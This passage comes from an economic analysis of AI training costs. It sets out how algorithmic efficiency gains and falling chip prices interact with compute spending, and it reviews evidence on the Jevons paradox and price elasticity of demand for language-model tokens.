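The comparison below uses three yearly rates of algorithmic efficiency gain, all from trends across published models: 1.5-fold, the slow end of the loss-based estimates; 3-fold, close to their centre; and 10-fold, Ho's judgement for all training compute. It combines each rate with the 1.49-fold yearly gain in FLOPs per dollar and starts from a $500 million training run the size of Grok 4's.

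| Efficiency gain per year | Fall in cost per year | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.2× | $224 million | $100 million | $45 million |
| 3× | 4.5× | $112 million | $25 million | $5.6 million |
| 10× | 14.9× | $34 million | $2.3 million | $150,000 |

Efficiency gains offset rising compute costs for a fixed result at every rate considered here. The rate affects only who can afford the result and when. A company with $25 million to spend would wait two years at the middle rate and almost four at the low one. If the price of a chip-hour rose 30% in a year and the chips stayed the same, efficiency gains at the low rate would still cut the cost by 13%.

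The low and high rows of the table probably apply to different kinds of developers. Karpathy's repeat of GPT-2, which had no direct help from a stronger model in training, became 2.5 times cheaper a year, close to the rate in the low row. Developers who can learn from a stronger model's outputs progress faster than the rate in the high row, if the catch-up rates of 16-fold to 60-fold are right. The $150,000 in the last cell is also unrealistic as a total budget, since it covers only compute and a developer would still need data and skilled staff.

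### Does efficiency offset the cost of staying at the frontier?

Algorithmic efficiency gains have not so far offset rising compute costs, whichever efficiency rate is right, because the measured growth in run costs already includes the effect of algorithmic progress. With FLOPs growing fivefold a year, the three rates imply that effective compute grew 7.5-fold, 15-fold or 50-fold a year.

The efficiency rate does matter for a developer with a more modest goal, such as growing effective compute, rather than FLOPs, fivefold a year. At the low rate, its training run would still cost 2.2 times as much each year. The cost would rise by 12% a year at the middle rate and fall by two thirds a year at the high rate.

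Such a developer's bill would fall if the efficiency gain exceeded about 3.4-fold a year, which is 5 divided by 1.49, and rise if it were smaller. Using the ends of both intervals, this threshold could be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.4. The middle estimate of a threefold gain is inside that range, so the data don't show whether the bill would rise or fall.

If compute growth slowed, developers would need smaller efficiency gains to keep costs level. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows. In its example, two companies with 20% of all AI compute quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They hold about 80% within five years, and after that they can't outgrow the industry. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.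 If frontier training compute slowed to that rate, run costs would grow about 1.7-fold a year. A developer content with 2.5-fold annual growth in effective compute would then need an efficiency gain of only 1.7-fold a year to keep its costs level, and at the middle rate of efficiency gains its costs would fall by nearly half every year.

### Does efficiency offset total spending?

Total spending on compute has grown quickly at every company with usable records. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that it spent $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year. Epoch AI estimates that spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

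The table applies the modest-developer exercise to these totals. It shows how each bill would change in a year if the buyer wanted effective compute to grow only as fast as its purchased FLOPs grow now.

| Spending | Actual yearly change | With 1.5× efficiency | With 3× | With 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run (5× FLOPs, 1.49× per dollar) | 3.4× | 2.2× | 1.1× | 0.3× |
| Anthropic's compute | 4× | 2.7× | 1.3× | 0.4× |
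| OpenAI's compute | 3× | 2.0× | 1.0× | 0.3× |
| Capital spending of the large cloud companies | 1.7× | 1.1× | 0.6× | 0.2× |

Every bill still rises at the low rate and falls at the high rate. At the middle rate, Anthropic's bill rises, OpenAI's stays level and capital spending falls. The last three rows are rough because they apply a rate measured in training to chips that also serve users.

An efficiency gain limited to final training runs would barely change total compute spending. In OpenAI's 2024 budget, making only the final runs ten times cheaper would have cut compute spending by about 6%. Making every experiment ten times cheaper as well would have cut it by 66%. A method's effect on the total therefore depends on whether it also helps with small exploratory runs and with serving users, and tests of new methods rarely measure either.

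Long contracts also keep the total from falling quickly. Anthropic has committed to $518 billion of cloud, computing and infrastructure spending in coming years, according to Reuters. Tom's Hardware arrives at about $800 billion by including capped deals and estimates, some of which run until 2036. Anthropic can't withdraw from most of the deals Tom's Hardware lists unless the supplier defaults. If a better method halved the compute for Anthropic's next model, the company would pay almost the same that year and have spare chips for other work.

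### How long a single gain lasts

A one-time improvement lowers the cost of a frontier run once, and the trend then carries the cost back up. If costs grow by a factor g each year, a gain of m lasts

t = ln(m) / ln(g)

years. At the 2.4-fold rate, a tenfold gain lasts 2.6 years and a twofold gain a little over nine months. The newer rate of 3.5-fold shortens both.

| Gain | Example | Lasts at 2.4× a year | Lasts at 3.5× a year |
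|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | A typical improvement, by Amodei's account | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
| 1.9× | JEST++ with all computing costs, for one model | 9 months | 6 months |
| 2× | A good general-purpose data filter | 9.5 months | 6.6 months |
| 4.7× | A filter aimed at the benchmarks | 21 months | 15 months |
| 10× | Flexi-JEST++ as published | 32 months | 22 months |

The JEST rows are hypothetical for frontier models, because the method's batch scoring doesn't carry over to a language model's loss. The filter rows assume that gains measured in runs thousands of times smaller hold at the frontier, though the theory of data filtering suggests they shrink with scale. Both assumptions inflate the gains in the table.

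The table also treats each gain as additional to the improvements developers already use. The growth rates of 2.4 and 3.5 already reflect those ordinary improvements, so a data filter that every laboratory uses would not delay cost growth any further. To hold the cost of a frontier run level at the newer rate, a developer that kept the same targets would need about seven additional 1.2-fold gains every year.

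## Economic evidence on whether savings reduce spending

Spending records show what developers paid for compute, but not what they would have paid if training had never become more efficient. The difference depends on how much more compute people want when it gets cheaper. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine cut the coal needed for a given task. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises, which they call the Jevons paradox.

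### How much use has to grow

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1% fall in price. Economists often write it as a negative number, but only its size matters here. As *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) explains, a lower price raises total spending if the elasticity is above 1, lowers it if below 1, and leaves it unchanged at exactly 1.

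When the price of tokens halves, spending rises only if use more than doubles. For example, a company that buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million pays $1,000. If the price halves and its use rises to 150 million tokens, it pays $750, so the rebound cancels half of the $500 it expected to save. At 200 million tokens it pays $1,000 again, and at 300 million it pays $1,500.

If the elasticity ε stays constant, an m-fold fall in price multiplies use by m^ε and spending by m^(ε − 1). In training, the relevant price is the cost of effective compute, and a method with a compute multiplier of m cuts that cost m-fold. If chip prices don't change, actual FLOPs bought change in proportion to spending.

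### The argument that efficiency raises spending

In early 2025, Epoch AI published an essay arguing that algorithmic progress is likely to increase spending on AI compute, both in dollars after inflation and as a share of GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The argument has six steps:

1. A better algorithm works like a price cut, because it lowers the cost of training a model or of running it.
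2. A price cut raises AI's share of GDP if buyers readily replace other things with AI, and lowers it if they don't.
3. A better recipe raises the performance a developer can expect from a given amount of compute, so larger training runs become more worthwhile. This is the performance effect.
4. Cheaper AI replaces other inputs to production, such as human labour, so companies buy more of it. This is the substitution effect.
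5. The compute needed for a given performance has fallen about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold.
6. AI may eventually do much of the work people do now. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on compute could grow a hundredfold.

The second step depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and everything else. If it is 2, halving the price of AI raises its share of spending from 1% to about 2%. If it is 0.5, the share falls to about 0.7%. As long as AI is a small part of the economy, this elasticity nearly equals the ordinary price elasticity, so the threshold is again 1.

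The performance effect applies only to gains that hold in the largest runs. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's V3, whose designers compressed the model's record of earlier text and found a better way to spread tokens evenly across a mixture-of-experts network. Epoch AI expects both changes to help at unprecedented scales. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps other developers catch up.

Even a gain that holds at scale doesn't automatically make a larger run profitable, because it improves smaller runs too. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a company without competitors that chooses its model's size, its training data and how many tokens to sell. Each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their purpose. If the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, the most profitable training budget can grow no faster than

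b^(1/α) × E / a^(1/α − 2)

Here a and b measure how efficiently the method uses parameters and data, E is FLOPs per dollar, and α, about 0.3, describes how quality grows with model size. Halving the tokens needed to reach the same quality doubles this bound, because each token supports a larger model. Halving the parameters needed instead lowers the bound by about a quarter.

Hao and Merrill conclude that with this kind of demand, training is growing faster than is profitable, since compute grows fivefold a year and their upper bound on profitable growth is 4.1-fold. But the fivefold figure measures growth in FLOPs, while the bound applies to growth in dollars spent. Epoch AI estimates that spending grows 3.5-fold a year, which is within the bound. The model also assumes that training data is free and leaves out the pressure to outdo rivals.

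### Where data selection fits

Data selection fits Hao and Merrill's description of a gain in data efficiency, so in their model it should raise spending. The experiments suggest a weaker effect at the frontier, because strict filters probably help less as training runs grow. Selection therefore seems to help developers who want to match an existing model more than those trying to build a better one.

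Some evidence suggests that selecting training data can improve smaller models. JEST's strictest setting produced better models than uniform sampling, and Google DeepMind used active data selection to improve the two smallest SigLIP 2 models, although the extra stage increased compute use.

The substitution effect is less direct because users pay to run a model, not to train it. Cheaper training lowers the price they pay only if the developer passes on the saving or uses it to train a smaller, cheaper-to-run model for longer.

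### Coal, computers and the problem of cause

Evidence from other markets is mixed. Epoch AI notes that most empirical studies of modern energy use find rebounds too small to offset the savings, so efficiency usually reduces total consumption. Better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved money without increasing total fuel use, but more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it.

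Computers are a closer comparison. The inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. US spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash. Since prices fell both before and after 2000, demand must have become less responsive to price. Epoch AI suggests the market became saturated, as the phone market did, because few people gain much from a second phone. An elasticity measured early in a technology's life may therefore not hold in later years.

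*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that data centres' workload grew 340% while their energy use grew 20–70%, so energy use per unit of work fell by a factor of roughly 2.6 to 3.7. The rise in total energy use does not show that these savings caused the growth in workload, which might have been almost as large without them. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a more direct case from Meta, which found that efficiency gains had encouraged new uses of AI and that its electricity demand kept rising.

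The fifth step of Epoch AI's argument has the same weakness. If algorithms improve threefold a year and FLOPs per dollar 1.49-fold, the price of effective compute falls about 4.5-fold a year, while frontier developers buy 15 times as much. Two invented accounts fit these figures equally well:

- The lower price explains all the growth. The elasticity is then 1.8, and without the efficiency gains spending would have stayed flat.
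- Revenue, investors and competition would have raised purchases fivefold a year at unchanged prices. The lower price then explains only the remaining threefold, which implies an elasticity of 0.7. Without the gains, spending would have grown fivefold a year instead of 3.4-fold.

The record contradicts the claim that efficiency gains must reduce spending from one year to the next, but it can't show whether spending would have been higher or lower without the gains.

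### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek gave investors reason to reconsider how much compute AI needed when it released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B after training with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the company's cost of running its model at about a tenth of prevailing rates.

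Many commentators concluded that companies would need fewer advanced chips. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox.

The large technology companies kept increasing their capital budgets despite predictions of a cut, and by 2026 worldwide AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

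However, this outcome is weak evidence that DeepSeek's efficiency raised spending. Epoch AI regarded V3 as one example of a long-running trend of efficiency gains. If the big buyers already expected such gains, V3 hardly changed their plans, and the later growth in spending is little evidence of how they respond to lower prices. Data centres also take time to build, so some of the 2025 spending must have resulted from earlier decisions.

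The evidence on demand for the models themselves is more mixed. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. DeepSeek's share of tokens there peaked at 20% in mid-2025. The combined share of openly available models rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as new closed models became popular. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price paid per token stayed fairly stable in 2025, as many buyers used the savings to move up to better models.

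### Measured demand for AI models

To estimate elasticity, researchers need prices that change for reasons unrelated to demand. Better models cost more and attract more users, so a simple comparison across models makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling access to the same open model, where quality is nearly constant. The estimated elasticity was 0.55 without an adjustment for quality, and 1.08 and 1.11 with one.

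The second figure has a standard error of 0.22, so it may not be above 1. It also includes customers switching between sellers, which doesn't change total use. Demirer and colleagues infer that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller and that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't operate in the short run. They don't rule it out in the long run, because firms may take years to decide how much to use AI.

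*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, used 27 weeks of data up to February 2026. Individual models' prices barely moved, so Lisk grouped models by company and tier and tracked each group's average price. The estimated price elasticity of demand was 0.78 when Lisk assumed that the total market was twice the use seen on OpenRouter, and 1.10 when Lisk assumed it was 1.5 times that use. The result therefore depends heavily on assumptions about customers outside the data. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who also studied OpenRouter, found demand generally unresponsive to price, apart from signs of a Jevons effect among some very cheap models.

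Use seemed to respond much more strongly to a large discount in summer 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of OpenAI's Terra model rose 5.6-fold when its price fell by up to 60%, and daily use of its Luna model rose 13.8-fold when its price fell by up to 90%. For each result, the table gives the change in spending when the price halves. The elasticities for the discounts are calculated from OpenRouter's figures and assume the full discounts applied throughout.

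| Price change studied | Elasticity | Spending after the price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Different sellers of the same open model | 1.08–1.11 | 6–8% higher |
| Groups of models, larger assumed market | 0.78 | 14% lower |
| Groups of models, smaller assumed market | 1.10 | 7% higher |
| Discount on Terra | 1.88 | 84% higher |
| Discount on Luna | 1.14 | 10% higher |

The discount figures overstate the market's overall response. About three quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models, and most of the rest came from OpenAI's other models. The published shares imply that total use of OpenRouter rose by at most about a third. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use was probably growing anyway. When the discounts ended, the price of each model doubled, though OpenAI's own price cuts remained. Daily use over the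 next six days was 38% higher than during the discounts.

Some popular evidence for the paradox rests on a misreading. Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025 even though token prices had fallen more than 90% since 2023, citing an index from the data company Silicon Data. The trading firm Citadel Securities explains that the index tracks the price and mix of the tokens people use, not total spending. A doubling therefore means that customers paid more per token on average, perhaps because they chose stronger models.

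Excluding the discounts, the elasticity estimates run from 0.78 to 1.11, so a 4.5-fold fall in price would change spending by somewhere between a 28% cut and an 18% rise. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing threefold to fourfold a year. If developers respond to the price of training as users respond to the price of tokens, something other than falling prices must explain most of that growth. Algorithmic efficiency could still be part of the explanation, because better algorithms help produce models that can do new things, and an elasticity measured on existing models does not capture the demand those new models create.

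### Signs that demand is filling up

Epoch AI's essay also says its conclusion could fail once nearly everyone has a good model for routine tasks, because a method that halves the compute needed to run that model would then mostly reduce total computation. The best recent evidence comes from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that American businesses on Ramp's platform paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents in September. At the lower price, they would have to use 69% more tokens to spend the same amount.

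Among the top 1% of firms, which account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, spending per employee fell by nearly 10% in August. Since the start of that month, OpenAI's average price had fallen 38% and Anthropic's 22%. If these lower prices applied to the whole month, the firms' use rose by about 15–45%, which implies a price elasticity of demand of 0.6 to 0.8.

One month of data is weak evidence. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* notes that many engineers take holidays in August. Ramp also raised its July figure from about $7,400 per employee to $8,000 as more transactions arrived. The August figure, about $7,200, is only 3% below the first July estimate and may also rise.

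Which models firms buy may matter more for training budgets. The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, as firms made cheaper models the default. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reports that Uber and Amazon have also limited AI use. Developers recover the cost of frontier runs partly from customers who pay extra for the best model. If fewer customers do, developers earn less from a larger run, and the performance effect weakens.

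Most firms still spend little on AI, however. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports median July spending of $11.95 per employee, compared with $7,400 at the top 1% of firms. Suppliers also report shortages. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Amazon's chief executive calling the company's existing demand for 2028 "striking", and notes that prices for some flagship models are rising.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because more compute keeps improving their answers. That may hold for hard problems, but not for every task. Demirer and colleagues found that people using AI for translation paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens and mostly chose models far from the frontier, while programmers chose much stronger ones. Demand would probably saturate at different times for different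 tasks, with efficiency cutting spending on translation while spending on programming still grew.

### Whether the money could run out

Spending could also stop growing because lenders withdraw. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley sees a risk to as much as $300 billion of bonds if token prices don't hold up. The bonds finance companies such as CoreWeave, which borrow to build data centres before they have signed tenants. Those companies need enough revenue to repay their debts, so an elasticity below 1 would put them at financial risk.

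Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that a lack of financing is unlikely to restrict the largest developers soon. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. By May 2026 that rate had passed $47 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which profits from the deployment, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that sum if Anthropic stops paying.

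The main part of the supported debt pays 5.75% interest. The unsupported $4.5 billion, which is repaid last, pays 8.5%. Lenders were therefore willing to bear Anthropic's risk directly, but only for a small part of the total and at a higher interest rate. Broadcom's support would be less reassuring in a general AI slump, since its own sales depend partly on the same demand.

If financing tightened, the terms of new debt would change first, with a wider gap between those two interest rates or suppliers refusing to guarantee loans. If demand were saturated, total token spending would fall along with prices for several quarters, including at the median firm and outside holiday months. For training, the relevant figure is a developer's whole research budget, because a single run can shrink while total spending grows, as happened at OpenAI with GPT-5.
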